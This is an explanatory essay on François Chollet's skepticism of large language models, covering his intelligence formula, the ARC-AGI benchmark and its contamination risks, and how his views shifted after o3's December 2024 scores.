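# François Chollet's skepticism of language models, before and after reasoning models' ARC-AGI scores

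## What Chollet means by intelligence and how ARC-AGI tests it

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and AI researcher. He is known mainly for Keras, a programming library for building neural networks that he released in 2015, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that he published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. He worked at Google from 2015 until November 2024. Jia and Amatriain (2024) announced his departure on the company's behalf in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* and said Keras had more than two million users. In June 2024, he had launched ARC Prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. It began as a public contest with over $1 million in prizes for progress on the puzzles, and a non-profit foundation of the same name now runs the test.

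Over the same years Chollet became one of the best-known skeptics of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. He held that they store and replay patterns from their training text and cannot work out new kinds of problems. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did so well on his own puzzles that he said publicly that models could now adapt to novelty. How much of his earlier position he gave up by saying so depends on his definition of intelligence, which he had written down, with a formula, five years earlier.

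### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to AI researchers comparing systems by their skill at a task, such as playing chess or labeling photographs. He thought skill was a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying prior knowledge or training data. For example, the programmers of a chess engine write their own understanding of chess into the code. With enough recorded positions, even a program that looks up the nearest stored case will play decent chess. Either way, most of the intelligence involved belongs to the people who wrote the code or played the recorded games, and the finished program still cannot play checkers.

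He proposed to define a system's intelligence instead as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Suppose two people learn a new card game in an evening and end up equally good at it, but one has played thousands of hands of a nearly identical game and the other has never played cards. By Chollet's definition, the newcomer has shown more intelligence because she reached the same skill with less prior experience. She used what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a problem one was not prepared for, as opposed to applying stored knowledge or skill.

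The phrase "not prepared for" applies to the developer as well as the system. If a programmer foresees a problem and writes in the solution, the programmer did the adapting. So Chollet wanted tasks that neither the system nor its makers had anticipated. This is much stricter than the usual requirement in machine learning, that test examples differ from training examples. The difference matters later because AI companies know what ARC puzzles look like and can prepare for them.

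The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could outperform professionals at every job it had trained for and still fall short of this definition.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker likes Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it, and grants only that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. That seems fair, since the definition is a choice about what to measure. Its main merit is that it separates skill from the efficiency of learning, which benchmark scores don't distinguish.

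### The formula

Chollet's paper also turns the definition into mathematics. With most of the indices dropped, the intelligence *I* of a system over a set of tasks is:

```
I = average over tasks of   ω · θ · Σ  p(C) · GD / (P + E)
                                    C
```

- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and ω is a weight that puts the skill scales of different tasks on a common footing.
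- C is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system up to θ, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- GD, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the training material nor the system's starting knowledge supplies.
- P, priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
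- E, experience, is the share that it picks up from the training data. Only information that is both relevant and new to the system counts.

To make "share of the solution" precise, Chollet borrows algorithmic complexity from information theory. H(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y comes free. Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ on the test, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Let s₀ be the system before training, sₜ the system at training step t, and dₜ the data it receives at that step. Then:

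```
GD = H(S | R, s₀) / H(S)
P  = [ H(S) − H(S | s₀) ] / H(S)
E  = Σ over t of [ H(S | sₜ) − H(S | sₜ, dₜ) ] / H(S)
```

If the training situations already determine how to pass the test, R contains nearly all of S and GD is close to 0. If they help little, GD is close to 1. (Chollet's verbal gloss on GD calls it the share that the training solution explains, which is the reverse of what his formula gives. The formula is the version that makes sense of the rest.)

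In an invented example, two systems reach the same θ on the same task, with P = 0.1 for each. The first trained on a little material that only loosely resembled the test, with GD = 0.6 and E = 0.2, so the fraction is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second trained on many near-copies of the test, with GD = 0.1 and E = 0.7, so the fraction is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but the formula scores the first system sixteen times higher because heavy training on similar material lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

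Nobody can run this calculation on a real system, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. The formula is better read as a specification for a fair test, and Chollet built his puzzles to meet it. If every test taker has the same few priors and sees the same few examples, the denominator is roughly equal for all of them, and raw scores begin to reflect intelligence.

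### The puzzles

He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It was later renamed ARC-AGI, and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from a harder set of grid puzzles (2025) and a set of interactive games (2026). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colors. The test taker then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce its output with every cell correct (the 2019 paper allowed three attempts).

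Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, but it does require what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of basic ideas that children acquire by about age four. These include the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that they can be counted, that shapes have symmetries and insides, and that some things move toward goals.

The following puzzle is invented, and easier than most real ones. Zeros are empty cells.

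```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

1 0 0         2 0 0         0 3 0         4 0 0
0 0 0         2 0 0         0 0 3         4 4 0
0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 5

  ↓             ↓             ↓             ↓

0 0 1         0 0 2         0 3 0
0 0 0         0 0 2         3 0 0           ?
0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0
```

At least three rules fit the first example: flipping the grid left to right, rotating it a quarter turn clockwise, or sliding the colored cell to the right-hand edge. Example 2 rules out the quarter turn, which would have put the two 2s side by side in the top row. Example 3 rules out sliding, because the upper 3 stays in the middle and the lower one leaves the right-hand edge. Of these, only the flip fits all three examples, so the answer to the test, row by row, is 0 0 4, then 0 4 4, then 5 0 0. The colors 4 and 5 appear in none of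 the examples, so a solver that had learned only "1s, 2s and 3s move" could not solve the test.

A program can state the same rule in one line of the Python language, which reverses every row:

```
output = [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

Program synthesis means building a program that fits a few given examples and then running it on a new input. The crudest way to do it is program search. The computer gets a stock of basic operations (flip, turn, slide, recolor), tries them singly and then in chains, and keeps whatever reproduces all the example outputs. On the invented puzzle, the search ends almost at once. Real puzzles often need several steps, and the number of candidates grows rapidly with each added step. A stock of 100 operations yields ten billion chains of five.

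Chollet expected a solver to come from program search. His 2019 sketch has a special-purpose language that can express any ARC rule, a generator that reuses fragments from puzzles already solved, and a ranking of the programs that fit the examples by simplicity or learned plausibility. He warned that the simplest of these programs will not reliably be the right one. According to Chollet and colleagues, he also suggested at the time that neural networks could guide the search and so limit the number of programs to try. That is why he later cared so much about how o3 arrived at its answers.

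A language model can instead write the output grid directly. ARC Prize stores each puzzle as lists of integers, and the model receives the digits as text rather than seeing a picture. A base language model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next, answers straight away. On the invented puzzle it would have to produce the nine digits of the answer in order, without writing out any steps first. Researchers found in 2022 that models do better at many problems if a prompt gets them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A reasoning model, such as o3, has had further training, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. There it can propose the quarter turn, check it against example 2 and drop it.

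That checking is one form of test-time adaptation, which is any method a system uses to change its behavior to fit a new task while solving it. Other forms include program search and a short burst of extra training on the puzzle's own examples. A base language model answering directly does very little of this, if any, and Chollet based his case against language models on that limitation.

### Hidden puzzles and what a score can show

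Chollet meant the test to defeat memorization. Every puzzle follows its own rule, so a stored solution to one is of little use on another, and a handful of examples is far too few for the statistical learning neural networks ordinarily rely on. The remaining risk is that a system or its developers have already seen the test puzzles, so ARC-AGI-1 is divided into four parts.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them |
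|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100, harder | Unpublished, but testers send them to companies' models |
| Private | 100, harder | Unpublished, and only contest entries running offline meet them |

ARC Prize added the semi-private set in mid-2024 to test commercial models. These models run on their owners' computers, so testing one means sending the puzzles to the company, and outsiders then can't be certain that the puzzles stay secret. The official scores of o3 and other commercial systems come from this set.

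Scores on the public ARC puzzles can overstate a program's ability. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the brute-force program search that won the first ARC contest in 2020 scores 39% on the public evaluation puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. A 2024 entry by Ryan Greenblatt, which had a language model write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, scores 42% and 43%. Exposure to the public puzzles may not explain all of the first gap, since Chollet and colleagues suspected that the sets also differ in difficulty for people. As a rule of thumb, they distrusted any result whose two scores differed by more than ten points. ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time, because a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private puzzles are leaking.

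Chollet and colleagues have since described weaknesses in the test's design. When they pooled all the entries to the 2020 contest, they found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, always with some variety of brute-force search, a method hardly anyone would call intelligent. They concluded that many of the puzzles give no useful information about progress toward AGI. The organizers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four contests and reported roughly 10,000 scores to contestants, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles.

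Training on mass-produced puzzles that resemble the hidden ones is a subtler problem. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a developer has a model invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats this until millions of puzzles cover the range of possible tasks. The model never sees a hidden puzzle in training, yet it needs little or no adaptation to solve one. Chollet's formula accounts for this because generalization difficulty (GD) falls and experience (E) rises, but a leaderboard percentage does not.

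The percentage also doesn't measure how much computation a method used. Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85%, the score needed to win their grand prize, by working through about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They argued that, from then on, a score should be considered together with the method's budget. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, which was always about efficiency, although the 2019 formula includes priors and experience but not computation.

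In 2019 Chollet thought that if a system could match people on the test, one could program it simply by showing it a few examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally call for human fluid intelligence. But he also listed flaws in the test that are a reason for caution about that claim. He had no measure of how far the hidden puzzles lay from the public ones, so GD, the central quantity in his formula, was unknown for his own benchmark. He also had not established that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, expands on the second flaw, arguing that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. *PotARCin* (2026), written when reasoning models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, argues that a solver can produce the correct grid without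 having acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases. In the invented puzzle, for example, a solver might give the right nine digits and then fail to flip a larger grid.

A high score shows that a system solved unpublished puzzles of this type at a certain price. Crediting it with fluid intelligence in Chollet's sense also requires knowing what it trained on and, ideally, how it reached its answers.

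Low scores looked easier to interpret. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. A New York University study gave each public evaluation puzzle to ten online workers, and for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten succeeded. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person solves nearly all of them. Still, a system trained on much of the internet that failed at puzzles that take people about 30 seconds on average was evidently missing something, even allowing for its being given digits instead of the colored pictures people see. Until late 2024, every language model scored low on the test.

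## 2019 to autumn 2024: the case that language models only memorize

Chollet explained the low scores by arguing that a language model is a very large memory for procedures. During training it learns many small programs from human text, and when it receives a prompt it retrieves the closest one and applies it. With enough data it can become skilled at anything, because developers can always add more programs to its memory. But it can't build a program that it hasn't stored, and Chollet designed every ARC puzzle to require a new program.

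### Memorize, fetch, apply

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), Chollet traced the idea to word2vec, a small language system that Google researchers built in 2013. Word2vec turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in space, and places words that often occur together close to each other. The researchers found that if they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", they landed near "queen", though nobody had trained the system to do this. In effect, one fixed vector worked as a function that turned male nouns into female ones.

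Chollet thought large language models do the same thing on a much larger scale. He preferred to call their functions "vector programs" because they are so complex; one, for example, rewrites any poem in the style of Shakespeare. In his account, a model holds millions of these programs, and a prompt works like a search query: some words point to a program and the rest supply its inputs. The store is continuous, so a prompt can also retrieve a blend of two programs. A model can therefore return things that nobody put into it, though some of them will be wrong.

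This would explain why the wording of a prompt matters so much. Changing "rewrite" to "rephrase" can change how well a model does, although a person would take the two as the same request. On Chollet's account, each wording selects a slightly different program. He concluded that models don't really understand what people ask of them, because if they did, nobody would need to search for the right phrasing.

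He offered this analogy as a mental model and advised readers to keep others in mind too. The essay has no experiment showing that such programs exist inside a model, or that a model cannot combine two of them into a third. Since blending already produces some novelty, the disagreement was over how far from its training data a model could get. Chollet's evidence on that came almost entirely from ARC.

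### The scores behind the argument

In 2020 GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers simply prompted it for answers. No neural-network entry in that year's contest scored above 1%. Chollet has said that GPT-4 (2023) scored near 0, and GPT-4o (2024) reached 5% on the semi-private puzzles. He contrasted these scores with the "up to 50%" that brute enumeration of programs, which involves no learning, could have achieved years earlier. Chollet and colleagues concluded that between 2020 and early 2024 AI systems had memorized more and more data while their generality had stayed roughly the same.

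The 50% for brute enumeration isn't directly comparable with the language models' scores, because it pools all the 2020 contest entries and comes from private puzzles that the companies' models never saw. The winning entry alone scored 17% on the semi-private set, where the models were also tested. GPT-4o scored far lower, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also answered directly, scored 14%, about three puzzles fewer out of 100. So by the summer of 2024 the best language model did about as well on that set as a brute-force search from 2020, and both were far below people.

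Models might also have scored low because they received each puzzle as a string of digits and had trouble reading the grids. Chollet answered that a model did fine on small variations of ARC puzzles if developers had trained it further on the originals. It could evidently read the grids and carry out the rules, so it must have been failing on other puzzles because their rules were unfamiliar.

### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

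Chollet gave the fullest spoken defense of his position in June 2024, on the day he and Knoop launched ARC Prize. In an hour-and-a-half interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Patel raised most of the objections that optimists about language models were making at the time.

Patel began with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models scored about 95%. He read out one that gave the fractions of a class of 30 who were 11, 12 and 13 years old and asked how many students were none of these ages. He argued that working out the answer was reasoning. Chollet replied that it depended on the meaning of the word. Someone can recognize a type of problem, recall the template for solving it and fill in the new numbers, or, when no template fits, build a new one on the spot from pieces of old ones. Chollet accepted that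 people might call both "reasoning", but he thought models only did the first, which he called "program fetching".

His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common in examples online, but failed at a shift of nine. Anyone who knows the procedure can use any number, so he argued that the models must have stored particular cases. He didn't cite a study or name the models, so the example is best taken as an illustration.

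Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5. Google's researchers had given it a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and it could then translate into that language. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found the required template in its enormous training data and reused it. This reply is weak because it could explain any success or failure by saying that the model had or lacked the template. Patel later made a related complaint that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely "memorized" algebra.

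Chollet conceded that what people learn in school is mostly memorization, and that language models do generalize to a degree, since a model of limited size has to compress what it learns into reusable parts. When Patel suggested that models were early on a spectrum that runs up to human intelligence, Chollet said "I think so". But he argued that a model that could assemble even simple new programs should be able to solve ARC, because the program that solves a typical puzzle is only a few lines long. Much of his case came to depend on this one benchmark because on most other tests nobody could tell whether a model had retrieved an answer or constructed it.

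He thought language models could be useful. Asked whether memorization might automate most remote work, he said it could automate almost anything that stays the same, and that many jobs might fit that description. He doubted that programming was one of them and predicted there would be more software engineers in 2029 than in 2024.

### What would have changed his mind

Patel also asked what would change Chollet's view. Chollet said he wanted to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He would then think the technique was on the path to AGI, whether or not it was a language model.

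Chollet was skeptical that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year. He said such a score would "quite possibly" mean that AI was on track for AGI, provided that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. He would not count a score that came from training on hundreds of millions of generated puzzles, because "with enough scale, you can always cheat". He did consider it legitimate to let a model write and run code.

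The condition about training is reasonable given his definition of intelligence, but outsiders can rarely check it because AI companies don't publish their training data. His answer was still a real commitment, because after a high score he could not keep his view without arguing about how the company had trained its model.

In the same conversation Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and had set off such enthusiasm for language models that they "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He saw language models as an off-ramp on the way to AGI, and he thought researchers had made faster progress around 2015, when far fewer people were pursuing a wider range of ideas. He gave no calculation for the estimate of 5–10 years, and the figure seems hard to test.

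On October 3, 2026, the technology site TechRadar repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which gave no date for it and presented it as a belief Chollet has consistently held. He made the remark in June 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model and half a year before o3 led him to say publicly that models could adapt to novelty. It is good evidence of what he thought then, but very little evidence of what he thinks now.

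### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

The night before the interview, two of Patel's friends, one of them the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, tried to get a language model to solve ARC. They told Patel that they had reached 25% on public puzzles with Anthropic's Claude Opus by showing it worked examples with the reasoning written out, putting the grids into a format that suited it better, and having it write code to produce the answer. Patel asked Chollet whether this was the program synthesis he had been recommending. Chollet said that any high-scoring solution would probably need to draw on language models, and that it would also need a serious search.

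Greenblatt then did the same thing on a much larger scale with GPT-4o:

1. He gave the model a puzzle's demonstration pairs and had it write about 2,000 different Python programs that might turn each input grid into its output grid.
2. A computer ran every program on the demonstration inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs.
3. GPT-4o got the most promising failures back, with instructions to debug them.
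4. The programs that did best on the demonstrations then produced the answers to the test input.

With this method, his entry scored 42% on the public evaluation puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 9% and 5% when it had to write the output grid directly.

The result was some evidence against the claim that language models cannot produce new programs. Blind guessing would rarely have found a working program in about 2,000 tries. With 100 basic operations, there are a million possible chains of three, and 2,000 guesses would cover 0.2% of them. Yet GPT-4o's 2,000 programs often included one that worked, on puzzles whose rules Chollet had invented to be unlike one another. Either many of those rules were closer to its training data than Chollet had intended, or the model could combine familiar pieces into new programs, but only unreliably.

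GPT-4o didn't do this alone. Greenblatt's software varied the attempts, ran the programs and used the demonstration pairs to reliably identify and discard the failures. Without that check, GPT-4o had no good way to identify which of its 2,000 attempts was right. The whole system can be described as a language model solving ARC or as a program search that uses a language model for ideas, and Chollet's theory predicts only that the latter should work.

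His recorded response was friendly. Chollet and colleagues called the result "the first exciting accomplishment of the year" and classed it as program synthesis guided by deep learning, the approach he had suggested in 2019. But they thought such methods did not clearly beat brute-force search over hand-built operations, since the best single brute-force entry scored 40% on the private puzzles with a comparable budget. They also thought going much further would take an impractical number of programs.

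The second point rests on a measurement by Greenblatt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that when he varied the number of programs, accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a score of 85% would take 100 million programs. That is between 15 and 16 doublings from Greenblatt's 2,048, which implies a little under three points for each. The organizers noted that people see a handful of candidate rules and check those. The difference was large by Chollet's standard of efficiency, but it concerned how much the system searched and no longer whether it could find new programs at all.

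### Test-time training and the 2024 contest

The first ARC Prize contest ran from June to November 2024 and drew 1,430 teams. Each entry had to solve 100 private puzzles offline in under 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle, on a single, rather old graphics processor. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in those five months, after rising from 20% to 33% over the previous four years, but nobody came near the 85% needed for the grand prize.

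That score belonged to MindsAI, a team that included the researcher Jack Cole. MindsAI kept its code private, so first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, ordinarily stay fixed once people start using it. A test-time training system instead makes many variants of a puzzle's demonstration pairs, for instance by rotating the grids, and briefly trains a copy of the model on them. That copy then writes the answer, and the system makes a new copy for the next puzzle.

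Cole's team already held the earlier record when Patel raised its work as evidence that language models could solve ARC. Chollet agreed that the method was working "extremely well" and used it as evidence for his own side. Without the extra training, he said, the same approach scored 1–2%. Chollet and colleagues later wrote that no frozen model that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11%. (Their own table has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set, so they probably had the private set in mind.)

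The before-and-after comparison is the best evidence for Chollet's position from this period. The frozen and adapted models had the same architecture, size and preparation, but only the adapted one, which could change in response to the puzzle, did well. The comparison can't show that the largest models would also fail when frozen, because contest entries had to be small. Cole's model had 240 million parameters at the time of the interview, and Patel pointed out that the leading commercial models were about a thousand times bigger.

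The winning scores also depended a good deal on preparation. MindsAI had trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on artificial ones, and other researchers released 400,000 extra ARC-like puzzles that entrants could use. Chollet had told Patel that a few such puzzles were fine for teaching a model the basics but that tens of millions would defeat the purpose of the test. He also said that a five-year-old who had never seen an ARC puzzle would do much better than a model that had trained on millions. In his formula, having so much relevant experience, E, lowers the intelligence a system can be credited with for a given score. That does not explain why the same experience barely helped a frozen model.

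Chollet considered test-time training another kind of program synthesis. A conventional program search builds long, elaborate chains from 100 or 200 simple operations, while test-time training draws on millions of building blocks in the language model and rearranges them only slightly. He called the two methods opposite ends of a spectrum and expected the best solution to lie between them.

ARC Prize also ran a second track, in which entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, roughly a thousand times the computing budget of the main contest. Jeremy Berman had the top score, 53.6%. Chollet and colleagues took the similarity of the two results as a sign that better ideas mattered more than computing power. That may be right, but the two tracks used different sets of 100 puzzles, and the entrants with the larger budget used other methods.

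### o1

In September 2024, while the contest was still running, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. They did far better than earlier models on a high-school mathematics competition and in programming contests. ARC Prize ran both on its puzzles within about a day, using the same simple prompt it had used for other companies' models.

| System | Semi-private | Public evaluation | Minutes per puzzle |
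|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| Brute-force program search, 2020 | 17% | 39% | |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 43% | 42% | |
| Akyürek and colleagues, test-time training | 47.5% | 62.8% | |
| Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% | |

With its long reasoning, o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. But it scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took fourteen times as long. It also scored well below what Greenblatt had achieved with the weaker GPT-4o.

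ARC Prize's organizers believed that writing out intermediate steps "genuinely unlocks greater generalization". A model that answers in one go can only reapply a program from memory, whereas a model that produces intermediate results can feed one program's output into another and so compose something new. The organizers compared writing out steps to MindsAI's test-time training, and thought both had limits.

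But they also argued that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. OpenAI had trained it on many synthetic chains of thought, so it could draw on familiar ways of reasoning as well as familiar facts. That would explain why it excelled at competition mathematics, where the useful lines of argument recur, but not at ARC, where they are supposed to be new. On this view, o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data. The organizers predicted that similar systems would continue to struggle with problems that required new reasoning, and they ended the post with a call for new ideas.

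The 18% score in September was compatible with both accounts. It could have come from a system that reuses stored reasoning and occasionally gets lucky, or from one that can compose new solutions but had not yet had the computing time to do it often. A better test was to let the same kind of system reason for much longer and see whether its score stopped rising. ARC Prize pointed out that OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy in competition mathematics rising with the logarithm of computation, just as Greenblatt had found for ARC.

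### How much the claim covered

In these years Chollet usually just said "LLMs". What he meant by the term matters because the results of 2024 count much more strongly against some versions of the claim than against others.

Throughout this period, Chollet argued that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing gains but would not lead to AGI, and he told Patel he had been saying so for many years. In his view, GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but the same degree of generalization. The ARC scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o support this reasonably well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% is harder to interpret, since Anthropic hadn't said how much of the improvement came from size.

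Chollet and his critics were fairly close on pure scaling, however. Patel reported that even his most optimistic friends did not think scale was enough. They expected developers to reward a large language model for correct chains of reasoning and give it more computing time to answer, and they thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet strongly disagreed that it would be easy. He said the ability to adapt was not a detail to add later: "It is everything." He thought building it would be the hard and unobvious part, though he accepted that the question was empirical. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which broadly matched what Patel's friends had described.

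Most of Chollet's evidence concerned only language models that answer directly with frozen weights. He seems to have been aware of this. He described learning during use as "missing from LLM approaches right now", which suggests he thought it could be added, and he praised Cole for adding it. On this reading, neither Greenblatt's result nor MindsAI's was a counterexample, because both systems added the kind of adaptation he said was missing.

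But Chollet also made a much broader claim. When Patel asked why a model couldn't keep progressing toward fluid intelligence, Chollet said that it was "intrinsically limited" because it was "a big parametric curve", and that going further required a different type of model. That objection would apply to all neural networks, including o1 and any successor that OpenAI trained in the same way. Patel originally published the episode under a title that included "LLMs won't lead to AGI", so many listeners will have taken this claim as the main point.

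The broad claim had the least support. Low scores from frozen models are weak evidence of what the same models can do with another training method or more time to think. The results of test-time training even count against the claim to some extent. After extra training on a puzzle, MindsAI's network was still a parametric curve fitted by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, yet it solved more than half of the private puzzles. Chollet could reply that preparation accounted for much of that score and that the recombination was shallow. But those are doubts about how well a curve can adapt, and he had told Patel that a curve could manage only local generalization.

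In their report on the 2024 contest, which covers events up to December 5, Chollet and colleagues expected program synthesis and related search methods to be part of every leading AI system within 12 to 24 months. Chollet was therefore prepared for a high score from a language model with a search built around it, but his theory could not as easily explain one from a model that simply wrote more text before answering. When OpenAI announced o3 two weeks later, outsiders could not easily tell which kind of system it was.

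## December 2024: o3's scores and Chollet's reaction

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, at the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI" events. ARC Prize presented the model's scores there with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice president of research. Chollet published his analysis the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The higher of the two scores on the semi-private puzzles was 87.5%. Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

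### The test

ARC Prize ran o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles, at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model produced 6 samples per puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the more expensive one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who co-created a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that she understood each sample to be an independent attempt from the same prompt, with the system submitting the most common answer.

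| Semi-private set, 100 puzzles | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Both runs work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the expensive setting didn't let o3 reason for longer on any one attempt. It only produced more attempts, about 170 times as many. (ARC Prize gives the difference in computation as 172 times.)

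The extra attempts cut the failures roughly in half, from 24 puzzles in 100 to 12 or 13. The score rose about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation, whereas Greenblatt's method had gained a little under three points per doubling at much lower scores. Chollet concluded that more computation helped on new puzzles, "at least up to this level".

If the 100 puzzles are a random sample of all puzzles of that kind, chance could move o3's 75.7% by about eight points either way. Mitchell thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions and wanted a larger hidden set. But even 68% would have been well above Jeremy Berman's 53.6%, the best score on that set in the 2024 contest.

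Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. It scored 82.8% and 91.5% on the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) later put the average person at 64.2% on that set and a "human panel", which gets credit for any puzzle that at least two people solved, at 98%. Chollet described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain".

### The cost

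OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate one, and it has since revised the estimate twice.

| Date of estimate | Basis | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional price | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model | about $200 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens | about $27 | about $4,560 |

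The second row gives a range because two published figures differ. *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the foundation's estimate had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000, while *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives $20,000. The computation behind the scores did not change.

Chollet said a person would solve one of these puzzles for roughly $5 and use only a few cents' worth of energy. At the latest prices, the 6-sample run cost about five times as much as paying a person, and the 1,024-sample run about 900 times as much. He expected the cost to fall steeply and advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

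The uncertainty about price also affected o3's ranking. Chollet ranked the 75.7% score first on ARC Prize's public leaderboard because the run had cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the March 2025 estimate, the semi-private puzzles alone would have cost about $20,000, so the run would not have qualified.

### What Chollet conceded and what he withheld

Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. In June he had told Patel that the ability to adapt was everything and that language models lacked it. He now wrote that language models had long been unable to recombine what they knew into a new program, and that OpenAI's o series "fixes that". He also said the scores were not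 just a product of brute-force computation, an explanation that would have let him keep his earlier position.

Chollet still held that base language models fetch and apply stored programs, and said that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these results. He said o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything" and that the scaling of 2019 to 2023 had not been enough. The point about scaling is fair, since the GPT models' scores had stayed low. But "proves" was too strong, because OpenAI had not disclosed o3's architecture and Chollet said in the same post that he could only speculate about how it worked. If o3 was an ordinary language model trained differently, its architecture had little to do with the result, and his broader claim from June, that a "big parametric curve" was intrinsically limited, would be doubtful.

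Chollet did not accept that o3 was AGI. He repeated that his benchmark was not "an acid test for AGI" and pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation set, or some 34 puzzles. He published three of them and asked readers to look for what the failures had in common. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, found the rule obvious in one of them, where the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue.

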